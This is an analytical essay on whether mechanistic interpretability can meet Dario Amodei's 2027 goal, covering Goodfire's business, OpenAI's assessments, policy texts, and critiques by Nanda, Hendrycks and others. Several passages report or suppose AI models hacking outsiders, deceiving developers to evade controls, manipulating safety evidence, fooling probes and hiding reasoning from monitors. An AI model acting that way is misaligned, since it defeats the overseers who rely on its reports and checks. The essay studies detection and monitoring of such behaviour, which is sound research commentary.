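Some claims made during this round were bolder than the 2027 goal because they described an existing product. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) reports that Goodfire's platform, Ember, "decodes the neurons inside of an AI model" and gives direct access to its "internal thoughts". Ember relied on sparse autoencoders, and a month earlier Google DeepMind had reported that probes built on them did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful prompts. An investor who took "decodes" literally would have believed that researchers had already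 solved much of the problem.

Goodfire's staff were more careful when they discussed their work in detail. In *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a Latent Space podcast from February 2026, two of them said that sparse autoencoders can do worse than classifiers trained on raw activations at some tasks, including detecting hallucinations and harmful intent. They also described a tool that the Japanese company Rakuten already uses to find personal information in text before the text goes to an outside AI provider.

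The Rakuten project is a good example of what customers will pay for. Goodfire couldn't train the detector on real customers' private data, so it used artificial examples and hoped the detector would work on real ones. The detector had to handle both English and Japanese. A small probe that reads the activations of a model already in use costs less to run than a second language model that checks every message. Rakuten can save money this way even if nobody learns how to audit a model for deception.

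Such customers probably explain Goodfire's growth better than the 2027 goal does, though investors presumably also hoped for something larger than a privacy filter. Contrary Research treats Amodei's goal as a risk to Goodfire, warning that the leading AI companies might develop their own tools and citing his 2027 plan as an example. An ambitious promise can attract money to a field and still make a startup in it less attractive, because the company making the promise may become a competitor.

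### OpenAI comes to Goodfire

OpenAI's interest in Goodfire had a more definite cause. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. According to IT之家, relaying The Information's reporting, a senior OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement. That price was over four times Goodfire's February valuation.

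OpenAI wanted to explain a known fault, which is one of the modest uses of interpretability. The breaches persuaded it to look for help after Amodei's public encouragement to invest more, over a year earlier, had apparently failed to. A more ambitious idea may also have attracted Altman. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that he was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, who thinks neural networks may be much easier to understand than researchers had believed.

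Goodfire and OpenAI did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. On 16 November OpenAI announced a smaller arrangement, under which Goodfire's researchers would work inside OpenAI and examine its models during training.

The offer shows how much OpenAI was prepared to consider paying, but it is little evidence of how well the tools work. When Anthropic investigated its models' attacks on outsiders that summer, its white-box evidence was inconclusive, and it learned mostly by changing the models' inputs and watching how the models behaved.

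### Paying for training rather than inspection

A commercial company also has reasons to use interpretability in ways that Amodei warned about. Goodfire wants to use it to control training, whereas Amodei wanted it to serve as an independent check on training. Venture Capital Access Online reports that the 2026 funding would help Goodfire build a "model design environment" for debugging and designing models, and rethink how developers train them.

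McGrath explains the idea in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published on the same day as the funding announcement. He gives the example of a model that learns from texts in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training makes the model better at arithmetic, but the model also learns to talk like a pirate all the time.

Goodfire breaks each training step into its effects on the model's features. The developer, or another AI following the developer's instructions, can then see that a step would strengthen pirate speech as well as arithmetic, and try to keep only the arithmetic. Blocking the direction for pirate speech doesn't work, because the model learns another way to represent it. McGrath says other algorithms can separate the two, though so far only for relatively simple behaviours.

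Amodei objects that a model trained on the readings of an interpretability tool may learn to produce good readings. McGrath calls this "a real tension". In Goodfire's work on hallucinations, a probe rewarded the model for avoiding them. The probe read the activations of a frozen copy, so the model in training couldn't earn a reward by rearranging its own activations to fool the probe. To McGrath's surprise, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the new model after training.

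This is encouraging evidence about hallucination, which is an easier test case than scheming because a model has no reason to hide it from its developers. McGrath also suggests using one set of tools for training and a slower, more thorough set for the final audit. He concedes that all such solutions are hypothetical, and that both sets may fail together because most of the successful tools rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts.

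The incentives favour training over auditing. A customer can see whether a model hallucinates less and will pay for the improvement. If an audit finds nothing, the customer has a report whose value is hard to judge. Goodfire, which Anthropic supports, may well find a way to keep the audit independent, but its investors have funded it largely for other work.

### What a failed promise would cost

If interpretability never becomes a reliable check, the loss to other safety research will be smaller than one might infer from the $207 million Goodfire raised. Venture capitalists want a return, and most of them would not otherwise have funded people who write evaluations or study AI governance. But a foundation that spends a million dollars on interpretability can't spend that money on those alternatives.

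The use of researchers' time may matter more than the money spent. Goodfire had more than 40 employees by February 2026. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that the whole field had the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers working on pragmatic interpretability. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Goodfire also employs engineers and product managers, and some of its staff study DNA or medical images. But a single well-funded company can employ a large share of the people with the right skills.

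It is unclear how many of those people Amodei's promise drew in. Interpretability already dominated the final projects at the ARENA training course in June 2023, almost two years before his essay. Amodei worried that the field wasn't attracting enough academics. He complained of cultural resistance in universities and mentioned reports that a major conference had rejected a popular interpretability workshop on what looked like a pretext. He also tried to recruit neuroscientists, who can collect data from an artificial network much more easily than from a brain.

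One participant in the discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* knew of no plausible account of how the work would solve core problems such as auditing for deception, but still thought it a reasonable bet for some resources. The participant compared this to industrial policy, in which a government supports a new industry before it can compete. This is a sensible way to fund a field at this stage, but someone eventually has to compare the results with those of other methods.

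A dated promise could help with this, because funders would know when to make the comparison. The 2027 goal has a date but no measure of success. If 2027 ends without a clear result, funders who believed the promise can keep paying in the hope that success is near, and those who didn't can leave. A speculative danger is that those who leave would also stop funding the modest work, which has a better record. Goodfire would be partly protected, because customers such as Rakuten don't need the goal to be met.

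### What Amodei asked of governments

Amodei wanted light rules that would require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which were behaving more responsibly. He hoped this would start a "race to the top". He did not ask governments to fund interpretability or require it. He thought ordering companies to scan their models made no sense while the practice was so undeveloped.

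Disclosure would be useful even if interpretability turned out to be weak, because outsiders could find that out, but this would depend on what companies had to disclose. A developer could truthfully report that its researchers examined a model's internals and found no sign of deceit, but readers would learn almost nothing unless it also reported how often the same tools find deliberately planted deceit. Amodei's proposal doesn't require developers to report that rate.

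His other request was for export controls on the advanced chips that China needs to build powerful AI. He had long supported them as a way to keep democracies ahead of autocracies, and in the essay he added that they could give interpretability more time. The controls would slow Chinese companies, and if that gave the United States a lead of one or two years, it could use part of the lead to make interpretability more reliable before building truly powerful AI. He thought that if both countries reached that point at the same time, neither would dare to slow down.

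This might not be enough by his own dates. Even if a country used two full years of its lead, his earliest dates for powerful AI would move only to 2028 or 2029, still before the earliest year he bets on for a reliable "MRI for AI".

The plan also requires companies to pause and use the time, and Amodei doubted then that they would. A chip lead makes a pause less dangerous for the country that has it, but it does not reduce competition between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Amodei first proposed a way to deal with that competition in September 2026, when he called on the companies to coordinate.

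He presented the export controls and the disclosure rules as good ideas in their own right, with few meaningful downsides. This makes the influence of his interpretability argument hard to trace, because a government could adopt either policy for unrelated reasons.

### What the official texts do

Four official texts from 2025 and 2026 show how far governments have acted on the promises. The US AI Action Plan sets out the Trump administration's priorities. The EU's voluntary code of practice helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with the AI Act. SB 53 is a California law on the most capable models. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts, summarizes scientific evidence for governments.

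| Text | Does it fund interpretability? | Does it require disclosure? | Does it rely on interpretability as assurance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan (July 2025) | It recommends a federal research programme | No | No |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | No | Yes, mostly to the EU's AI Office | No |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | No | Yes, to the public and the state | No |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | No | No | No, and it makes no policy recommendations |

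The Action Plan gives interpretability the most direct support. It recommends that DARPA, the US military's research agency, lead a programme on interpretability, ways to control AI systems, and making them harder to attack. It argues that developers often can't explain why a model produced an output, which makes AI hard to use in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. Amodei describes the problem similarly. But the plan can't appropriate money, and it treats interpretability as a research problem rather than a check agencies can already use.

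The Plan appeared three months after Amodei's essay, but the timing alone doesn't show that he influenced the passage. It may reflect the interest of Dean Ball, whom 80,000 Hours describes as the Plan's main staff writer during his five months in the White House. Ball had already written about interpretability in 2024, and says in Hyperdimensional that he has always had "a soft spot" for it. Amodei may also have influenced Ball or his colleagues.

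SB 53 follows the first half of Amodei's advice on disclosure. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They do not have to say whether or how they used interpretability. They must also report certain dangerous incidents to the state, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. Because this requirement covers what a model does, developers would probably not have to report deceptive reasoning that researchers found inside one.

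Anthropic had tried to influence California's policy by recommending this kind of transparency to a state task force on frontier models, as Amodei mentions in his essay. But he adds that the task force's own report contained some of the same ideas. The part of his proposal specific to interpretability didn't become law.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU code promise to evaluate their models with methods that are at least state of the art. The code's examples include benchmarks and attempts to make a model misbehave. A developer can currently satisfy the code without relying on an interpretability result, but if interpretability became a standard part of a good evaluation, signatories might have to use it even if the code itself didn't change.

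### Whether any release depends on a scan

A company could make interpretability decisive in its own rules without waiting for a law. In 2025 Amodei thought Anthropic would probably do something like this. He expected interpretability "brain scans" to be a key part of how it tested and deployed its most capable models, such as those at AI Safety Level 4, then a category in the company's scaling policy.

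The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July now bases its recommendations for the industry on strong arguments for safety rather than on AI Safety Levels. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic plans alignment assessments that "meaningfully" incorporate mechanistic interpretability, but it sets no score that a model must reach. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about whether the risk assessment is good enough, although the board and a separate trust must also approve it if the argument relies heavily on risks that other companies are already creating.

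Amodei could therefore approve a model despite weak interpretability evidence if he and the officer found the rest of the case convincing. They could also hold a model back because of one alarming interpretability result. But they don't have to approve a model because of a good result or reject it because of a bad one.

The policy comes closest to needing the ambitious version in its recommendations for AI that can do the work of a whole research team. It says developers of such AI should make a strong argument either that nobody has deliberately or accidentally trained their models to have dangerous goals, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. To make the first argument, a developer would have to come close to certifying the model's goals, but for the second it could rely on restrictions and monitoring. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow these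 recommendations unless other companies do.

In the same passage, Anthropic explains why the first option might become more important. If AI systems do much of the research behind a safety case, they may be able to manipulate the evidence, and Anthropic says developers should then consider that much of it could be suspect. Behavioural test results would be an obvious target. Internal evidence would then be valuable, but only if people could check it without relying on the same AI systems to interpret it. Cammarata and McGrath both expect AI agents to do much of the interpreting.

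OpenAI's new assessments connect interpretability to a government commitment more directly. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The four assessors are Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. A voluntary political agreement has therefore helped bring interpretability researchers into a frontier AI company, although OpenAI doesn't specify any method in its description of the commitment.

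Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it also intends to publish some findings. Apollo's task is closer to an audit. It will assess four claims, including that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so.

How much outsiders will learn depends on their access. Altman pledged in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who says only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects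 the relationships to deepen. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge.

Goodfire's independence is also open to question. Anthropic's scaling policy recommends reviewers whose success doesn't depend entirely on AI developers continuing to work with them. Goodfire might meet that standard because it has other customers, but it hopes to sell its technology to AI developers, and OpenAI had considered buying it only months before. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, is also an investor in Goodfire. These ties would matter a great deal if a regulator or the public had to rely on Goodfire's judgement that a model was safe, but they matter less while it is helping OpenAI find bugs.

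### What Ball expects if interpretability works

In October 2026, soon after Cammarata's essay appeared, Ball considered what would happen if researchers "solved" interpretability. Developers could weaken a model's tendency to cheat or deceive and strengthen its better tendencies. They could explain strange behaviour without guessing, and supervise models in use with something like a continuous, near-perfect brain scan that would catch deception and jailbreaks as they happened. Ball thinks this would solve many of the hardest problems in AI safety, or at least bring them vastly closer to a solution.

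He writes that the field is "very far" from this point, and that Cammarata may be wrong about the discovery or, if it is real, about what it means. In 2024 Ball thought neural networks might never be perfectly explainable in a way that satisfies human reason. Like Potts, he is somewhat optimistic because researchers can record everything that happens in a network.

If Ball's scan existed, it would remove Amodei's main objection to a mandate, because a legislature would know what to require. The legislature would still have to specify how accurate the scan must be. Suppose a company runs it on a billion conversations and it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000. It would raise about 100,000 false alarms, and someone would have to decide whether to block the flagged conversations, have a person read them, or ignore them. A limit ten times lower would cut the false alarms to about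 10,000, but developers might meet it by making the scan less sensitive, which would make it miss more deception.

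## Which version of the claim a critic should answer

A critic attacks a strawman by refuting a claim that nobody made, usually a cruder version of the real one. For example, Amodei set a goal of detecting most problems in AI models by 2027. A critic might object that researchers are nowhere near understanding models completely by then, which is true, but Amodei didn't promise that they would.

Defenders have a matching fault, the motte-and-bailey. A defender who commits it advances a bold claim, defends only a modest one when a critic objects, and returns to the bold one when the critic has gone. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named the fault in 2005 after a type of medieval castle. People wanted to live on the land called the bailey, and retreated under attack to a fortified mound called the motte.

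Whether a defence is evasive depends on the criticism it answers. Researchers used interpretability to find out why Claude invents facts, which is a good answer to a critic who calls the tools useless, but not to one who doubts that they will reliably catch deceitful models. Similarly, Amodei's remark that progress is "not an all-or-nothing matter" answers someone who asks whether the research is worth doing, but it doesn't address whether interpretability will be reliable by 2027.

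Critics can also claim more than their arguments support. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on mechanistic interpretability "roughly nonexistent", but their argument from complexity supports a more modest claim, that nobody will explain a large model neuron by neuron. A reader can accept that claim and still think the research has been useful.

### When different people make the claims

Shackel's pattern needs one speaker who makes both the bold and the modest claim, or several who speak for one another. In interpretability, different people often make the two claims, as they did when Cammarata announced in October 2026 that neural networks are "already clean". In the reactions thezvi collected, Ball, by then at OpenAI, wrote that the day might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. Another OpenAI employee thought that even Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for expecting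 AI to kill everyone, would have to lower his estimate of that risk. Interpretability researchers mostly called the work fine.

Those researchers had never made the bold claim, so they were not retreating from it. A critic who quoted the enthusiasts and then accused the researchers of backing down would be mistaking a difference between two groups for dishonesty.

Ball said both bold and cautious things, but this isn't a good example of a motte-and-bailey. He used the word "may" in his first reaction, and in his longer essay on the subject, *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he begins his assessment by warning that Cammarata "may well not be right" instead of holding that doubt back until a critic objects.

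The excuse that different people said different things is weaker when they speak for the same institution. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote "we have a goal". Ball's essay reports that Amodei's co-founder Chris Olah has said a large fraction of what is inside neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". The two statements are compatible if most faults lie in the part that researchers can observe. But even if nobody at Anthropic is dishonest, the company benefits from the bold statement when it recruits researchers or looks for customers, and it can point to the cautious one if anybody says it promised too much.

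The accusation has force against an institution if someone with authority made the bold claim, the institution gains from it, its own experts have given it reason to doubt the claim, and it has had a fair chance to correct the claim. Anthropic clearly meets the first two conditions. The third is less clear, because Lindsey and colleagues' warning in March 2025 was about the tools available then, not what they might do by 2027. The fourth depends partly on what the company says as the deadline approaches.

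To show that Anthropic deliberately switches between claims, a critic would also need to find an occasion when someone challenged the 2027 goal and the company replied by defending a weaker claim. Without one, the fairer complaint is that Anthropic has let a bold claim stand without saying how likely it is to come true, which is a real but lesser fault.

Public descriptions of the work raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic writes on its research page that it has developed techniques "that allow us to understand models' inner workings in plain language", and that these make dishonest reasoning easier to detect. The claim about detection is modest, but the claim to understand is not, and one of the techniques on the page, the natural language autoencoder, sometimes makes up details. Anthropic reports this in its technical work, so it could correct the impression by adding a clause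 to the page.

### What survives of Nanda's argument

Nanda wrote his May 2025 post to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable path to detecting deception in advanced AI. He first thought Amodei had made this claim, but on a closer reading decided it was stronger than anything Amodei's essay explicitly says. He therefore added a note at the top of the post, apologised and changed the framing, but stood by the rest.

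His mistake is easy to understand. Amodei says only that seeing inside models is necessary, and he expects to use his "brain scan" alongside other techniques. But someone who reads two of his remarks together could easily conclude that only interpretability will do. He writes that to deal with the risks of misalignment "we will have to see inside AI models much more clearly", and he calls outward behaviour unreliable evidence of deceit.

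The correction makes one part of Nanda's post less relevant to Amodei. Nanda listed promising black-box methods in reply to people who think there is no alternative to interpretability. He used to think so himself, but he can no longer cite the essay as evidence that Amodei does.

The rest of the criticism holds up fairly well, because Amodei does make the next-strongest claim. He sees "a realistic path" to interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. Nanda's objections, such as that a search which finds no deception may have missed it, apply directly to this claim, whether interpretability is the only path or one of several.

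Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their language suggests, because they mean different things by "reliable". Nanda's rough standard was a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he was mainly thinking of superintelligence. A tool that consistently found 80% of the problems in the models of 2027 would meet Amodei's goal, read literally, but fall far short of Nanda's standard. A critic therefore cannot use Nanda's post to prove that the 2027 goal is impossible.

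Nanda also hedged in ways that help Amodei's case. He called his view that human researchers will never make interpretability truly reliable "a very strong statement" and said he was not that confident in it. He guessed that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the clean, interpretable part of a model. If so, researchers might catch deception without explaining the messy remainder.

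They agree most about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned. Nanda is more optimistic about this than about using it to show that a model isn't misaligned, which fits Amodei's hope for "smoking gun" evidence. One commenter on the post doubted that anything but behavioural evidence would convince other people. Someone replied that other evidence might if it was strange enough, such as a model thinking about advanced bioengineering while writing a cake recipe.

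Another commenter proposed an easier version of the task that neither Nanda nor Amodei had in mind. He expected AI systems that are close to aligned either to pretend to be aligned while passing their real goals on to their successors, or to sincerely help people make each successor more aligned than the last. Researchers would then need interpretability only to tell whether deception was high and rising or low and falling. He conceded that this could become a hard problem if some of his other assumptions were wrong.

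A tool can miss many deceptive episodes and still show a trend, as long as it misses about the same share each time. But more capable models may hide deception better. If deceptive episodes doubled from 10 to 20 while the detection rate fell from 50% to 25%, researchers would count five both times and conclude that nothing had changed. Nanda's objections to certifying a model would not defeat this proposal, but it would fail if, as he worries, models learned to hide their reasoning from the tools.

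### Whether DeepMind's change was foreseeable

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had given up on complete reverse-engineering. Hendrycks thanked Nanda in a comment, saying that "most people pivot quietly", but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He wrote that he had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years and had left interpretability out of a 2021 survey of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety for this reason. He thought the field should reflect on a culture of "genius worship", particularly of Olah, and on why one approach had dominated for so long.

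Hendrycks has a better claim to foresight than most critics because he published his doubts early. His essay with Hiscott came out more than six months before the announcement, and his comment also links to an older criticism. The omission from the 2021 survey is weaker evidence, because it gives readers no date or probability to check, and because someone who doubts most ambitious research will often be right without special insight into this kind.

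Nanda's team partly agrees with Hendrycks and thanks several people who made similar points earlier. But it also says that without trying sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, it would have struggled to reach its conclusion about them with any confidence. That is a fair reply to "entirely foreseeable", because although Hendrycks could reasonably expect the method to disappoint, somebody still had to run the experiments to find out where it did.

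The team had stopped pursuing near-complete reverse-engineering, which Hendrycks had long thought was a bad bet, but it had not concluded that studying a model's internals is useless. Its main example of the new approach was Anthropic's success in suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. The announcement supports his modest claim about reverse-engineering, but it is evidence against "roughly nonexistent" returns.

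His remark about genius worship could help explain why so many people chose these methods, but it doesn't bear on whether the methods work. The explanation would need evidence, such as a comparison of how the field treated Olah's ideas and similar ones from less admired people, and the comment includes none. It would also have to account for the fact that interpretability researchers, including Nanda's own team, published many of the results that disappointed them.

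### How to recognise an honest revision

If people criticise researchers for changing their minds in public, more researchers will change their minds quietly. But a team that keeps replacing its aims can never fail, so critics need a way to tell honest revisions from evasive ones. They can check whether the researchers stated the old aim, announced the change, and gave reasons for it, including what went wrong. If somebody had made a public promise, critics can also check whether that person amended it in the place where they made it.

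Google DeepMind does well on the first three questions. The team says it has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, calls the change a strategic pivot, and describes its own mistakes in some detail. Nanda presented the pivot in a public talk the next day. The fourth question barely applies, since the team does not appear to have publicly given a completion date.

The fourth question is the easiest to neglect, because people keep reading old promises without seeing the corrections. Nanda and Richard Ngo both put their corrections where new readers would find them with the original claims. Nanda put his note about Amodei at the top of the post that contained the mistake. In his comment on the DeepMind announcement, Ngo had accused almost the entire field of chasing persuasive memos for politicians. He changed this to most of the field and labelled the edit.

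Amodei's essay still contained the 2027 goal in its original words in April 2026, a year after he published it. This is only weak evidence against him, because the deadline had not passed and he may still have believed that Anthropic could meet it. But he could easily have added a short note on how the work was going, which would have reached the people who were relying on the goal.

The four questions test whether outsiders can see what changed and why, but not whether the change was a good decision. A team could revise its position honestly and answer all four well while abandoning the right approach. Researchers can also answer them more easily than a chief executive can, because they can write a long post about their mistakes, while a chief executive's admissions may affect investors.

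### Retreat, evidence or urgency

Lindsey answers the first two questions clearly in his December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. He states the old aim of full understanding and says the team's priorities have shifted. How to interpret the change remains open.

A retreat would mean that the team had found full understanding too hard and chosen something easier. The team now puts more of its effort into partial understanding, so it has retreated in scope. But its new aims are not obviously safer for its reputation, and a team that only wanted to avoid embarrassment would have been better off with the old agenda. Nobody can say when a team has failed to understand a model fully, because there is no deadline and no agreed test. If the team builds a monitor for misaligned thoughts and the monitor misses an incident, the failure is visible.

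Lindsey's first reasons are about the demand for safety work. He also cites evidence that models write down less of their reasoning than they used to, but that is evidence about the models, not the old research agenda. Nanda's team gave much more weight to what had gone wrong with its own methods. DeepMind's announcement is much more a response to evidence about interpretability than Anthropic's, which is more a response to urgency, though the two look alike.

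The rest of Anthropic was changing its plans too. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, days before Lindsey's update, the company delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said no safety incident prompted the delay.

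The interpretability team probably began changing direction before both this reorganisation of its employer and the discovery in July that Claude models had hacked outsiders, since Lindsey dates the team's shift to the whole of the past year. These events may have hastened the change or made it easier to justify, but they are unlikely to have started it.

The update also doesn't by itself require Amodei to amend the 2027 goal. A team can detect most problems in a model without fully understanding it, and work on monitoring and root causes may bring Anthropic closer to the goal than the old agenda would have. A critic who treats the update as an admission that the goal has failed is confusing the aim of detecting most problems with the aim of full understanding. A critic could fairly ask Anthropic whether the goal still guides the team's work and how close the team is to reaching it.

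### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to judge research apart from what anyone has promised about it. In his account, a research programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up, and other hypotheses that they adjust when a prediction fails. He called a programme progressive if the adjusted hypotheses predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures.

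Astronomy has an example of each kind of adjustment. When Uranus strayed from its expected orbit in the nineteenth century, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They looked where they had calculated it would be and found Neptune. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but it doesn't exist.

The hard core of ambitious interpretability is the belief that people can reverse-engineer a neural network. *The Story So Far*, a history of the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the intuition behind it: whoever is running the network can see every neuron and connection, so reverse-engineering it seems possible. When most neurons turned out to mix concepts, researchers kept the belief and added the hypothesis of superposition. This was a progressive step because it suggested that a suitable method could separate the concepts,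 and sparse autoencoders did recover many readable features.

The next prediction, that probes built from those features would work better on unfamiliar data, mostly failed. Cammarata has since proposed a different adjustment, that most neurons have one main meaning after all. When he finds a V shape in the images that activate an old neuron, he is explaining a known fact. The later tests, in which an AI model used written descriptions to predict when neurons would be active, are stronger evidence because they could have failed. The programme's record is mixed, roughly as one would expect of a young science.

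Lakatos's distinction has serious limits here, because he accepted that a degenerating programme can recover and set no time after which scientists ought to abandon one. Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard without a time limit gives scientists no advice about what to do. It will also give little help to a foundation that has to decide in 2027 whether to renew its grants.

The distinction also fits pragmatic interpretability badly. Lakatos judged theories by their predictions, while much pragmatic work is closer to engineering. A probe that detects dangerous requests is useful even if it leads to no new predictions about neural networks. One commenter on DeepMind's announcement preferred a remark by Thomas Kuhn, another philosopher of science, that paradigms win by being better than their rivals at solving problems that practitioners consider acute. Kuhn's criterion suits the pragmatic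 approach much better, but it lets researchers count as acute the problems they know how to solve.

Neither philosopher's test applies directly to a promise. Interpretability could be a progressive programme and still miss the 2027 goal by ten years. Anthropic could also meet the goal with methods that add almost nothing to researchers' understanding of how models work. But the people who made the promise can still fall into the habit Lakatos warned against if they redefine "reliably" or "most" after each disappointing result.

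### Stretch goals and forecasts

The best defence of Amodei is that he set a goal rather than made a prediction. Leaders often set targets they expect to miss, because people who aim for something very hard may achieve more than people who aim for something safe. The essay appealed to researchers to join the field, and a goal of detecting slightly more problems than before would have inspired few of them. If Anthropic falls short in 2027, it will not have broken its word, and a critic who accuses Amodei of a false prediction will be criticising a claim he did not make.

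The trouble is that other people may have to plan around the date, and they can't tell how likely he thinks it is. Suppose a government could build some other safeguard for $10 billion, and that without any reliable check on AI it expects $30 billion of harm. If it skips the safeguard and waits for interpretability, which arrives in time with probability q and then prevents the harm, its expected loss in billions is:

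30(1 − q)

An essay could use the words "by 2027" for either a forecast or a stretch goal. Waiting is cheaper only if q, the chance of success, is above two-thirds. If the date is a forecast with an 80% chance of success, the expected loss from waiting is $6 billion, so the government should wait. If it is a stretch goal with a 30% chance, the expected loss is $21 billion, so the government should build the safeguard.

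A careful reader can notice that Amodei calls 2027 a goal and bets only on the later date. But few readers will compare the two passages, and a press report or an investor's summary may mention only 2027. He isn't responsible for every careless summary, but as an experienced public figure he could expect some.

He could have avoided most of this by giving a rough probability, or at least a level of confidence, as Anthropic later did for the alignment goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. A goal can still inspire people if its author admits it will probably take longer.
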